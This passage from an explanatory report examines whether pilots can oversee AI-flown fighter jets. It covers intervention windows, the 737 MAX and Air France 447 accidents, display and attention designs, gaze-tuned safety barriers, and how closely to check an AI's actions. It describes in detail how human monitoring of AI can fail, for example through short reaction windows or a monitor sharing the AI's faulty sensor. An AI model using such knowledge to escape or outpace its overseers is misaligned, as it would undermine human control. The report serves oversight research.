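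But the same history shows that excessive speed can also deprive a force of its weapons. Commanders imposed the restriction because they no longer trusted the system after it shot down their own aircraft. The reply about opponents is therefore strongest when each side must respond to the other within seconds, as in a close dogfight. It is much weaker for decisions such as whether to enter the fight or whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile, when taking another thirty seconds may do little harm and prevent a mistake.

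Critics also point out that armed forces have accepted automatic defences for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Patriot, Aegis and the Navy's Phalanx gun among the systems that can select and engage targets without a person under defined conditions. Directive 3000.09 does not require its special senior review for some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people approving each shot.

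This reply holds where the targets are missiles, few friendly aircraft are nearby and a delay would probably be fatal. It doesn't justify using the same automation in more crowded airspace. Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a system the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, among thousands of friendly aircraft, and Hawley argues that the Army never fully grasped the difference. A fighter can fly from one setting to the other in minutes, so its pilot may need to tighten the AI's limits during the flight, while there is still time.

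## Can a pilot step in in time?

A pilot can step in to prevent harm only if the time available is longer than the time needed. The time available runs from the first sign that someone must act to the last moment when acting still helps. The time needed is how long the pilot takes to notice, understand, decide and act, plus how long the aircraft takes to respond.

Two fighters 3 km apart and closing at 600 metres a second will meet in 5 seconds. If the AI's controller runs at 50 hertz (50 cycles a second), it makes 250 corrections in that time, but the pilot only has to see whether the aircraft is turning away. If the aircraft needs 2 seconds of hard turning to miss the other one, the pilot has 3 seconds to notice that the AI isn't turning, realise that it should be, and take the stick.

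A hypersonic aircraft flying at 1.5 km a second covers 7.5 km in the same 5 seconds. Its sensors would have to detect something in its path from two and a half times as far away to give the pilot as much warning.

### Why the average response time misleads

A 3-second window can be too short even if pilots typically respond in 2 seconds, because response times vary and the slow responses cause the accidents. A common way to describe such times is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Under this distribution, most responses are fairly quick and a few take very long.

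As an illustration, suppose the pilot's median response time is 2 seconds and the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 0.5. These numbers are invented, not measured. The share of errors that the pilot catches within w seconds is then Φ(ln(w/2)/0.5), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For the two fighters, with 2 seconds set aside for the turn, the results are:

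| Distance at the first warning | Time left for the pilot | Errors caught in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 km | 1 second | 8% |
| 2.4 km | 2 seconds | 50% |
| 3.0 km | 3 seconds | 79% |
| 4.2 km | 5 seconds | 97% |
| 5.0 km | 6.3 seconds | 99% |

The pilot here takes about 2.3 seconds to respond on average, but is still too late for one error in five with a 3-second window. If the warning comes at 1.8 km instead of 3 km, the share of errors the pilot catches falls from most to almost none. If response times had the same median but a spread of 1, the pilot would catch only 66 percent of errors in 3 seconds.

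All of this assumes the pilot watches the AI continuously. Suppose instead that the pilot is running a wider battle and glances at the AI for an instant every six seconds, with no alarm to prompt an earlier look. The share of errors caught in a 3-second window then falls from 79 to 16 percent, mainly because half the time the next glance comes after the window has closed.

### How quickly people respond

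People respond fastest when they are already flying. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, tracked the eyes and controls of 21 experienced drone racers in a simulator that professionals use for training. The pilots steered through ten gates by watching video from the drone's camera. The drone's thrust changed direction about 220 milliseconds after they shifted their gaze. Two fighters closing at 600 metres a second would get 132 metres closer in that time.

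The 220-millisecond delay was measured while pilots were making turns they were already planning. They first looked at each gate about 1.5 seconds and 16 metres before reaching it. In the two seconds before a collision, they tended to look at the gate later than on clean laps. So even experts who reacted very quickly depended on seeing the gate early. The delay is also the lag at which gaze and thrust matched best over long stretches of flight, so it doesn't show how slow the slowest responses were.

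Airline pilots have a harder task when a collision alarm interrupts an ordinary flight. The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, if it predicts a collision, instructs the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. International standards assume that pilots begin to respond within 5 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, calculate that an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, for a total of just over 8 seconds.

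An earlier edition of Drozdowski and Michalski's study used radar data from nine million flight hours in Europe's busiest airspace. The results in their *What's Going On Up There* (2020) are discouraging. Eight seconds after the command, 38 percent of crews had reached the required vertical speed, and 34 percent were moving in the wrong direction. At 12 seconds, 55 percent had reached it and 18 percent were still moving the wrong way.

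These figures measure compliance rather than reaction time. A crew that did exactly what the standard assumes could narrowly fail the 8-second test, though radar delays gave some crews up to three extra seconds. The 12-second figure leaves out commands that ended before 12 seconds, so the improvement isn't entirely due to crews catching up. Some pilots may also have seen the other aircraft and decided not to follow the command. The 2022 edition corrected some small errors and added a method that allowed more reaction time, but still found that crews often failed to follow commands correctly.

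Even so, the results should worry anyone who expects a pilot to veto an AI's manoeuvre within a few seconds. A TCAS command calls for one simple movement, and pilots don't have to work out which. But they rarely receive these commands, about once every 6,567 flight hours in the European data. According to US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a delayed response could "significantly decrease or negate the protection" that TCAS provides.

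One remedy is to let the aircraft carry out the command itself. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for modernising air traffic management, tested this in a computer model. Automatic responses improved safety as long as they began within four seconds, whatever share of pilots the researchers assumed would comply. The standard assumes a pilot responds in five seconds, only one second slower, so much of the benefit probably comes from the aircraft responding correctly every time.

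### The 737 MAX

TCAS tells pilots how to respond, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to work that out themselves while software called MCAS kept acting against them. MCAS was supposed to make the airliner handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor's reading was about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, Boeing had followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in assuming that a crew would respond to any change in the flight within 3 seconds.

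The captain did respond that fast, pulling back on the control column in less than 2 seconds. But pulling didn't stop MCAS, which kept moving the tail for 10 seconds. He used the electric trim switches, which move the tail back, only after those 10 seconds. The second time MCAS acted, he took 8 seconds to use them.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. Their captain also reacted within 2 to 3 seconds, but the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem. A third pilot in the cockpit helped by pointing out that the aircraft was diving. The captain then switched off the electric trim, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming the aircraft by hand.

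The reaction time Boeing assumed was therefore reasonable for pulling on the column but far too short for understanding the fault. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains why Boeing's simulator tests could not reveal the difference. The testers moved the tail directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that could set off MCAS in service. The pilots in the simulator saw the nose drop but didn't face the fault's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall, and messages appeared because the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed.

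The problem was much harder because MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations during development but considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would undo each movement of the tail. MCAS could act again 5 seconds after a pilot used the trim switches, and on the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times over about 6 minutes.

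The crew had other work during those minutes. The captain told the first officer to run the unreliable airspeed procedure, but about four minutes passed before the first officer found the checklist and began reading it. The checklist dealt with the airspeed readings, not the moving tail. After the crew reported a flight control problem, air traffic control gave them eight instructions to change heading. The crew had not declared an emergency, and the controller did not treat the problem as one.

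Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 was the second MAX to crash, in March 2019, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA had already ordered a flight manual change telling pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. According to the NTSB, the crew discussed the cutout switches after MCAS had acted twice, and the flight data suggest that they used them shortly afterwards. But the tail was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim appears to have been on again, and MCAS acted once more. The crew found the remedy much faster than the earlier Lion Air crew, but by then the aircraft was already hard to control.

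The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop tested methods for checking assumptions about how pilots will respond. A joint FAA and industry study had identified the need in 2002, when it found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

### Air France 447

Unlike the 737 MAX software, which kept acting when the pilots needed it to stop, the automation on Air France flight 447 stopped when the pilots weren't ready. The flight, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected without warning. The French investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders.

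| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" |
| 11 | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 61 | All three speed displays agree |
| About 97 | The captain returns |
| 100 | The stall warning stops |
| 263 | The recordings end |

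The pilot flying took control almost at once, which would be a very good result on a simple reaction test. But he also pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA attributed these excessive control movements to startle and emotional shock at the disconnection. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot had to lower the nose to recover.

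Safety planners expected crews to react to a stall warning within a few seconds. In this case the warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it began, so they may not have recognised the stall warning. Two brief stall warnings at the start may also have led them to doubt it. The pilot flying seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, which would explain why he later reduced the thrust.

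The warning then became misleading. As the aircraft fell, its angle to the air grew so large that the speed readings became invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right movement, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The captain's return is another example of a late takeover. He came back to an aircraft that was still near its cruising altitude but falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. He hadn't seen the climb, so he would have had to ask the co-pilots what had happened, and he had little time for that. Bainbridge's plant operators came in a quarter of an hour early to build up a picture of what was happening, but the captain had under three minutes before the crash, which killed all 228 people on board.

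Neither accident shows how long a takeover typically takes, because crews that recover quickly are seldom the subject of a long investigation. But the accidents expose a flaw in the lognormal illustration, which treats slow responses as random. In these accidents, the failure itself slowed the pilots down by surprising them and setting off several alarms at once. The NTSB cites research that competing alerts can overload people mentally and narrow their attention. Response times measured on calm test flights therefore probably underestimate how long pilots will take in an emergency.

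### Designs that give the pilot more time

The most direct remedy is an earlier warning. In the illustration with two fighters, detecting the danger at 4.2 km instead of 3 km raised the share of errors caught from 79 to 97 percent. The Lion Air aircraft already had the data for such a warning. During the take-off run, its left and right angle sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees, and MCAS could not act until the pilots retracted the flaps. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display a message about such disagreements, but the installed software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air hadn't bought. The message would at least have alerted the crew to the sensor fault, though not to MCAS.

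Earlier warnings also mean more needless ones, because predictions further ahead are less certain. For example, one aircraft may be climbing quickly and another descending quickly towards levels 1,000 feet apart, as air traffic control intends. From their speeds, TCAS may predict a collision and order one of them to level off. Two thirds of the commands in the European data were orders to level off, and many probably came from situations like this. A pilot who has learned that most alarms are needless may respond more slowly to a real one.

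A second approach is to hand over control in stages. On the A330, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected almost together, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. In a staged handover, the automation would first announce that the airspeed was unreliable and keep the wings level and the nose angle steady until a pilot confirmed taking over. It would hand over thrust afterward. The pilot flying would then not have had to steady the aircraft and diagnose the fault in the same few seconds.

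Whoever takes over also has to know what the previous pilot, or the machine, had been correcting for. The captain of the Lion Air flight had stayed in control by keeping the trim above 5 units. Late in the flight, the captain handed control to the first officer. MCAS then moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer moved it back only to 3.6. As later activations moved the trim further, the pull on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that the certification rules allow for short periods. An AI that has been holding an aircraft steady against a fault could cause the same trouble if it handed over control without alerting the pilot to the fault.

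Designers can also give the machine a safe holding manoeuvre to fly while the pilot works out what is wrong. Auto GCAS does something similar when it levels the wings and climbs away from the ground while the pilot is unconscious. For an airliner without reliable airspeed readings, the manoeuvre could be a nose angle and thrust setting that engineers know will keep it flying level. Freezing the controls might not be enough. When the A330's autopilot disconnected, the engines were at 84 percent on the usual measure of thrust because the crew had just chosen a lower speed. Level flight needed 95 percent, so with its controls frozen the aircraft would have slowed or begun to descend.

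A holding manoeuvre is harder to find in a dogfight, where the safest option may be a defensive turn. If a fault stops the AI from locating the opponent correctly, the AI may turn the wrong way. Designers would probably need separate, simpler software for this turn, and some faults may leave no safe choice.

Limits set beforehand reduce how much damage the machine can do before the pilot responds. MCAS moved the tail by about 0.27 degrees a second. With its original limit of 0.6 degrees, it would have stopped after about 2 seconds. Boeing later allowed up to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, which takes about 9 seconds. According to KNKT, Boeing's simulator tests of a false activation covered only the smaller movement.

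More importantly, the limit applied to each activation, not to the total. If the pilot used the trim switches without fully undoing the movement, MCAS could activate again 5 seconds later. An AI fighter limited to 30 degrees per turn could similarly fly a full circle in twelve turns. A useful limit has to cover everything the machine has done since the pilot last approved its course.

### Failures that extra time cannot fix

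None of these designs helps with a failure that gives no warning, takes effect within about a second and stays inside the limits. During the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes, a software error that turned one jet towards the other could have left the pilot little more than a second to respond. Even if the aircraft needed no time to turn, the attentive pilot in the illustration would catch only about one such error in eight. Only a separate automatic system could respond in time, so people who want the machine to act alone in emergencies are right about this case. The alternative is to keep the aircraft further apart, which prevents the emergency but also rules out the closest kind of dogfight.

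A warning or handover also can't begin until something detects the fault. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so it responded to a false reading as it would to a real emergency. If an AI and the software that monitors it both rely on the same faulty radar, the monitor won't detect the problem. The pilot may then have plenty of time to step in but no sign that they need to. A second source of information, which the Patriot crew in Kuwait needed, can help only if it doesn't fail along with the first.

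A pilot's veto can stop a missile only before launch, unless the missile can be aborted in flight. Earlier warnings and holding manoeuvres can only give the pilot more time before launch.

Extra time may also do little to help a pilot who has misunderstood the situation. The A330's crew had more than four minutes between the disconnection and the crash, and for part of that time all their speed displays were correct. Not all of that time was usable, because recovery became much harder once the stall had developed. But in the first minute, when lowering the nose would still have worked, the crew didn't clearly understand what the aircraft was doing.

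## Can the cockpit show what the AI is doing without overloading the pilot?

An AI that keeps changing its plan may be even harder to follow than Air France 447's A330 was, because whatever the pilot reads soon goes out of date. If an AI revised its plan twice a second and the display described each revision in six words, the pilot would have to read 720 words a minute, about three times as fast as most people read. A display that shows only "AI on" is quick to read, but the pilot can't judge from it whether to step in.

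Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, designed cues for a pilot who does other work while an AI dogfights. Pilots tried the cues in a virtual-reality headset that imitated a helmet display. The AI often reassessed the fight several times a second, and Taylor concluded that designers have to slow the information to a speed people can perceive.

If the display waits until the AI's assessment has held steady for one second, most of the flicker disappears, but every real change appears a second late. Two fighters closing at 600 metres a second come 600 metres closer in that time. Designers could let urgent warnings skip the wait, but some of those warnings would be false.

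### Showing less than the machine does

A pilot mostly needs to know where the aircraft is going and what it may not do. The screen could show the aircraft's predicted path for the next four seconds as a line inside a shaded box, which marks where the pilot has allowed the AI to fight. If the line bends towards the edge of the box, the pilot sees the problem before the aircraft gets there.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a similar screen for air traffic controllers. It shows the path the software plans for each aircraft and the points where it plans to issue instructions. Controllers can check that the paths stay apart without reading the software's reasons, which are available on request. The developers have built prototypes but haven't yet measured how well they work with controllers. The idea may also suit airliners better than fighters,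 because an opponent's next turn can make the end of a four-second line wrong. A cone that widens with time would show this growing uncertainty, though a very wide cone wouldn't help much.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) includes a mock-up of a screen where spacecraft operators can set limits. They can switch each limit on or off, give it a value and drag it up or down the list to change its priority. Priority matters when limits conflict, for example if an aircraft can avoid another jet only by going below its minimum height. A fighter pilot would need to set these priorities before the fight.

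The display can save more attention by showing only departures from the plan. In the earlier patrol example, the drone's symbol could stay small and grey while the drone flew its oval, then turn amber with the words "chasing, 4 miles east" if the drone left. Some of Taylor's pilots wanted a similar change to their display, which marked whether the AI was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive. They asked to see the marker only when the AI was on the defensive.

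A quiet display can mean either that all is well or that the monitoring software has failed. A small light that stays on while the monitor works would remove most of that doubt. Deciding how far the AI must depart from its plan to trigger an alert is harder, because a low threshold produces needless alerts and a high one produces late ones. In a dogfight, the AI may have only a goal and some limits, with no fixed plan to depart from.

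An AI can also follow its plan perfectly in conditions it can't handle. To warn of this, a screen could plot speed against height, shade the combinations that engineers have tested, and mark the aircraft with a dot. The pilot could take over before the dot reached the edge of the shaded area. The spacecraft interface is also meant to help operators recognise when the software faces situations outside its training, but the team still has to find out whether it does. The speed-height plot can mislead, because the dot may be well inside the shaded area while the opponent uses a tactic that no simulation included. Taylor's display also estimated the AI's chance of winning, which might warn of such cases but was difficult to compute.

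All these displays need the pilot's eyes. *Towards Ecological Visual and Auditory Cues to Support Spatial Orientation* (2019), an article in the US Navy newsletter *Call Signs*, gives the example of refuelling in the air, when the pilot has to watch outside and can't look down at the instruments. Even a pilot who can look down has to find, translate and interpret a number. The pilot's other senses may also give a strong but wrong impression of how the aircraft is moving, and a number on a scale does little to correct it.

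Sound or touch can reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere. A tone in the left ear or a vibration on the left thigh could warn that the AI is about to turn hard left. Taylor combined tones with an arrow that moved around the visor towards the coming manoeuvre, and added a spoken warning if the manoeuvre's forces would exceed a threshold. The system wasn't fully working when pilots tried it. Taylor expected it to be more useful in a real aircraft, where a pilot bent over a tablet would need to brace.

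These cues can convey direction and urgency, but not why the AI is turning. Pilots can also miss them, as the Air France crew may have missed the stall warning. And a cue that is hard to ignore does harm when it is wrong, as on Lion Air 610, where a false stall warning shook the captain's control column.

### Ecological interface design

Call Signs describes such cues as "ecological", a term from ecological interface design. Designers who use this method work out the constraints that physics and the task impose on the pilot, then draw them so that the pilot can see them without calculating anything. The artificial horizon is a familiar example of the same idea, because a tilted line is quicker to grasp than "bank angle 30 degrees".

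Dideriksen, Avakian and Schnell (2022), in *Designing HMI for Mission Assessment of Human-Machine Teaming*, applied the method to air combat in which an AI flew the pilot's L-29 jet while the pilot directed up to four drones. They described the work at five levels:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the work is for | Operating safely |
| Abstract function | Laws and priorities | Reducing risk to people and aircraft |
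| Generalised function | Processes | Assessing the risk from each opponent |
| Physical function | Equipment | Fuel, missiles and the AI agent |
| Physical form | Details of the equipment | An aircraft's position, height and heading |

Their displays cover the top two levels, so someone can read them at a glance during a mission and open more detail if needed. The software calculates a risk score from several facts at the bottom of the table. An opponent directly behind the pilot scores 1 for position, and one flying towards the pilot scores 1 for direction. The software averages the two scores, then adjusts for distance.

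This saves the pilot a calculation but loses information. An opponent behind the pilot and flying away scores 0.5 before the adjustment for distance, and so does one in front and flying towards the pilot, though the pilot should respond to them differently. An arrow showing each opponent's position and heading would preserve the difference and take little longer to read.

Dideriksen and colleagues built the displays for instructors and mission commanders, who have more time to look at them than the pilot does. The researchers had not yet tested whether the displays improved awareness or added to workload.

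### Steering the pilot's attention

Even a good display doesn't help a pilot who is looking elsewhere. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis at the University of Iowa, Thompson (2022) set out to find which phases of a dogfight raise or lower a pilot's workload while an AI flies. The possible causes included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and the information on the displays. If workload turns out to peak when the aircraft are close together, the cockpit could hold back routine messages until they separate.

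Schnell, who supervised the thesis, then worked with Kyle Smith of Edwards Air Force Base on a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the AI and everything else. In their experiment, published in January 2026, participants rode in a real aircraft during live combat manoeuvres while the experimenters simulated an AI in control of it. The participants did combat-related tasks with and without the new system. The experimenters recorded their gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust in the AI.

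With the system on, task performance and trust rose and workload fell. This is encouraging, particularly because the manoeuvres were real and the participants felt the forces. But the published abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any effect, so the improvement could be large or barely noticeable.

It also doesn't report whether the participants became better at catching the AI's mistakes. A system that only led pilots to watch the AI less could produce the same three results, because they would have more time for the other tasks and might feel less strain. More trust would be an improvement only if the AI were reliable enough to justify it. A stronger test would have the simulated AI make occasional errors and measure how many the pilots noticed in time.

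A machine can also adapt to where the pilot is looking. Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024) describes Air-Guardian, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tracks the pilot's eyes and uses the data to make decisions that fit what the pilot is doing. It estimates its own neural network's attention with a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the network's output.

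### A safety margin that depends on the operator's gaze

Researchers at Georgia Tech went further and let the operator's gaze change how close the aircraft could come to danger. In an earlier simulator study, *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) paired non-pilots with an automated pilot on a search for ships. Automatic avoidance of enemy weapons made the mission safer but up to 20 percent longer. In *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the safety without the added time.

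Their method uses a control barrier function, a rule that overrides the autopilot only as far as necessary to keep the aircraft out of a forbidden area. Let h be the safety margin, which is positive outside the area and zero at its edge. The rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The left side is how fast the margin is changing. The rule allows the margin to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. α sets how strict the rule is.

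Suppose h is just the distance to the area in metres. With α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres away may approach at no more than 100 metres a second, and at 500 metres it may approach at no more than 50. With α at 10, an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second can continue at full speed until it is 10 metres from the edge. In theory it stays out of the area with either value, but with the higher one it doesn't have to start slowing until it is a tenth of a second from the edge.

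The Georgia Tech software raises α while the operator looks at the main mission screen and lowers it when the operator looks away. It adjusts α every 30 milliseconds, within a range of 0.1 to 10. The autopilot becomes more cautious when the operator glances at the radio and gradually gets more freedom when the operator looks back at the screen.

Twenty-one people, five of them with at least a private pilot's licence, tried this in a simulated aircraft cabin. They had to identify 15 or 20 ships, report the hostile ones by radio and avoid flying within range of their weapons. Each person flew with three versions of the autopilot:

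| Autopilot | Average mission time | Damage to the aircraft | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 229 seconds | Likely, especially with 20 ships | Highest |
| Fixed barrier, with α at 0.1 | 367 seconds | Almost none | Lowest |
| Barrier that changes with gaze | 241 seconds | Almost none | In between |

The barrier that changed with gaze avoided nearly all the damage and added only 5 percent to the mission time, compared with 60 percent for the fixed one. But gaze tracking may have contributed little to this result. The fixed barrier always used the strictest setting, while the other could loosen it a hundredfold. A fixed barrier with a looser setting (a higher α) might have been as fast and as safe. The experiment didn't test one, so it can't show that tracking the operator's eyes made the difference.

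Looking at a screen is also a poor measure of attention. People can stare at a map while thinking about something else, and the software would wrongly reduce the margin when they did. The software also counted looking out of the window as inattention. In a dogfight the opponent is often outside, so the same rule would restrict the aircraft when the pilot was watching most closely.

Most of the remaining damage occurred when participants chose a new destination at the edge of a weapons zone while flying at full speed. The software then failed to find a command that satisfied the rule. The ships in the simulator stayed still, and moving opponents would probably create more such cases.

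The participants weren't shown which barrier was active, because the researchers didn't want to influence their strategy. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a pilot would need to know. Otherwise, the aircraft might turn away early on one pass and fly much closer on the next, and the pilot wouldn't know that a glance at the radio had caused the difference. A ring around each threat that grows and shrinks with the current margin could show this without text.

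### What air forces and manufacturers are planning

The Georgia Tech operators worked with one aircraft, but air forces want pilots to direct several drones, each with its own sensors. At a simulation and training conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey said that the cognitive load was already "literally overwhelming" operators, Trevithick reports. He warned that once the Air Force connected everything, it would risk "drowning people in the data".

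Cropsey compared what pilots need to a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. That standard is useful for giving orders but works less well for supervision, because people rarely have to judge whether their phone's processor got something right, and they can usually wait or try again if something goes wrong. A pilot responsible for "lethal decisions", as Cropsey put it, sometimes needs to see a little of the complexity. If one drone reports a hostile aircraft and another reports a friendly one at the same spot, a display that shows only the likelier answer hides the disagreement, which is what the pilot most needs to know.

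BAE Systems unveiled a prototype helmet called Project Intuity at the Farnborough Airshow in July 2026. The company says the helmet will help pilots command fleets of drones by filtering information and projecting what matters most onto the visor. According to Military Times, the prototype combines head tracking with 3D audio, which makes a sound seem to come from a particular direction. Its visor has twice the display area of current helmets, and BAE says it could add eye tracking later.

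The larger visor would help with Taylor's lack of space for new cues among the speed, height and heading. It would also let pilots keep their eyes outside the cockpit instead of looking down at a tablet. But it wouldn't let them read any faster, and twice the space could tempt designers to show twice as much. The filtering is the hard part, and BAE hasn't published any test of how well it works or given a date for the technology to enter service.

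### What explanations cost

Filters leave out most of the AI's reasons, which many researchers think pilots need. People who know why a system acted don't have to keep checking it or guess what it will do next. But every explanation takes time to read and gives the pilot another place to look.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied this trade-off with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. At a desktop computer, the aviators did four tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a drifting circle on target and balancing fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload and shifted tasks between the aviator and the automation, either automatically or by suggesting a change that the aviator could refuse. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds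 at which the software would act.

The study's summary concludes that the panel increased workload, impaired multitasking and monitoring, and made the aviators worse at predicting what would happen next. It recommends leaving such detail off the screen unless the pilot asks for it or a particular phase of flight calls for it. The averages in the same report, however, mostly point the other way. Combining the sessions with automatic and voluntary handovers gives these results:

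| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload ratings during the tasks, out of 10 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding of the situation, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Predicting what comes next, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

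Reported workload barely changed with the panel, and the aviators did better at multitasking, monitoring and prediction, and worse only at understanding the situation. Several scores in the report have reversed signs so that higher numbers always mean more workload, which makes them easy to misread. If the averages are right, the study gives little reason to hide explanations from pilots.

The evidence on handovers is more consistent. Understanding averaged 0.84 when the aviators chose whether to accept a change and 0.64 when the software imposed it. Having to decide may have made them notice what was changing. This result favours asking the pilot when there is time.

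The panel also explained the software's estimate of the aviator's workload, which is an unusual thing to explain. A fighter pilot would more often want to know why the AI made a particular manoeuvre, such as a left turn. The Bremen experiment with single-pilot airliners came closer to testing that kind of explanation, but it was too small to show whether explanations add to workload.

So the case against explanations, like that against advice, depends mainly on how much time the pilot has. Pilots who have no time to read during a fight can study the reasons for every turn after landing. What they learn about how the AI tends to fly may help them understand a bare line on the visor in the next fight.

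## Can a pilot's trust be measured and matched to the AI's reliability?

After landing, pilots who study the AI's turns are also working out how far to trust it next time. Lee and See write that this trust can rest on the automation's past performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. A pilot who has watched an AI win forty dogfights knows about its performance, but those wins are weak evidence about the next fight if the opponent brings a second aircraft. To judge the AI's chances in that fight, it helps to know that it trained only against single opponents (its process), or that its designers wanted it to win however much fuel it used (its purpose).

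Trust can also be right on average and still be of little use. Suppose an AI wins 95 percent of fights against one opponent and 55 percent against two, and meets each kind equally often. A pilot who expects it to win 75 percent of the time in every fight is right on average, but will worry too much against one opponent and too little against two. This pilot's trust lacks what Lee and See call "resolution", which is how closely trust follows differences in what the machine can do. They also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in one of its functions, since a pilot may sensibly trust an AI to avoid the ground but not to pick targets.

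Taylor takes a more exact test of miscalibrated trust from Okamura and Yamada (2020). The test compares three probabilities: the AI's chance of succeeding at a task (P_auto), the pilot's chance of succeeding at it by hand (P_man), and the pilot's estimate of the AI's chance (P_trust).

- Overtrust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- Undertrust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

If a pilot would complete 70 percent of interceptions by hand and the AI completes 50 percent, the pilot should fly. A pilot who estimates the AI's success rate at 80 percent will wrongly leave it in control, while one who estimates it at 60 percent will rightly take over despite the error. The test therefore doesn't count errors that don't change who flies. Those errors still matter when the pilot has handed over the flying and must decide how closely to watch the AI, because reliance is often a matter of degree, as Lee and See point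 out.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how closely to watch. Checking one of the AI's actions pays when

(1 − r) × d × L > c

Here r is the AI's reliability, the chance that the action is right. d is the chance that a check finds an error in time to correct it, and L is the loss if the error goes through. c is the cost of checking, mostly the attention it takes from other work. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. With L set at 100 and the other numbers also invented, the rule gives these results:

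| Situation | r | d | c | Loss prevented | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow task, fairly reliable AI | 0.95 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Slow task, very reliable AI | 0.99 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | No |
| Fast task, pilot glances at the AI | 0.95 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.8 | No |
| Fast task, pilot watches all the time | 0.95 | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | No |

In the slow task, checking is no longer worthwhile once the AI's reliability exceeds 97.5 percent. The values of d in the fast task come from the earlier illustration of two closing fighters, where the pilot has a 3-second window. Speed lowers d for a pilot who only glances. A pilot who watches continuously keeps d high but can do little else, which raises c.

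The AI in the last two rows still errs once in twenty actions. Checking no longer helps enough to be worth doing, and the pilot still faces an average loss of 5 per action. A pilot who would err once in ten actions by hand should leave the AI in control, but one who would err once in fifty should fly. Another option is to reduce the loss, for example by keeping the aircraft further apart. In a fast fight, the pilot therefore has to decide mostly beforehand how far to trust the AI.

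A larger loss from a mistake justifies checking even a very reliable AI. If firing at the wrong aircraft counts as a loss of 1,000 and the AI is right 99 percent of the time, a check in the slow conditions prevents a loss of 8 on average, while the check itself counts as a loss of 2.

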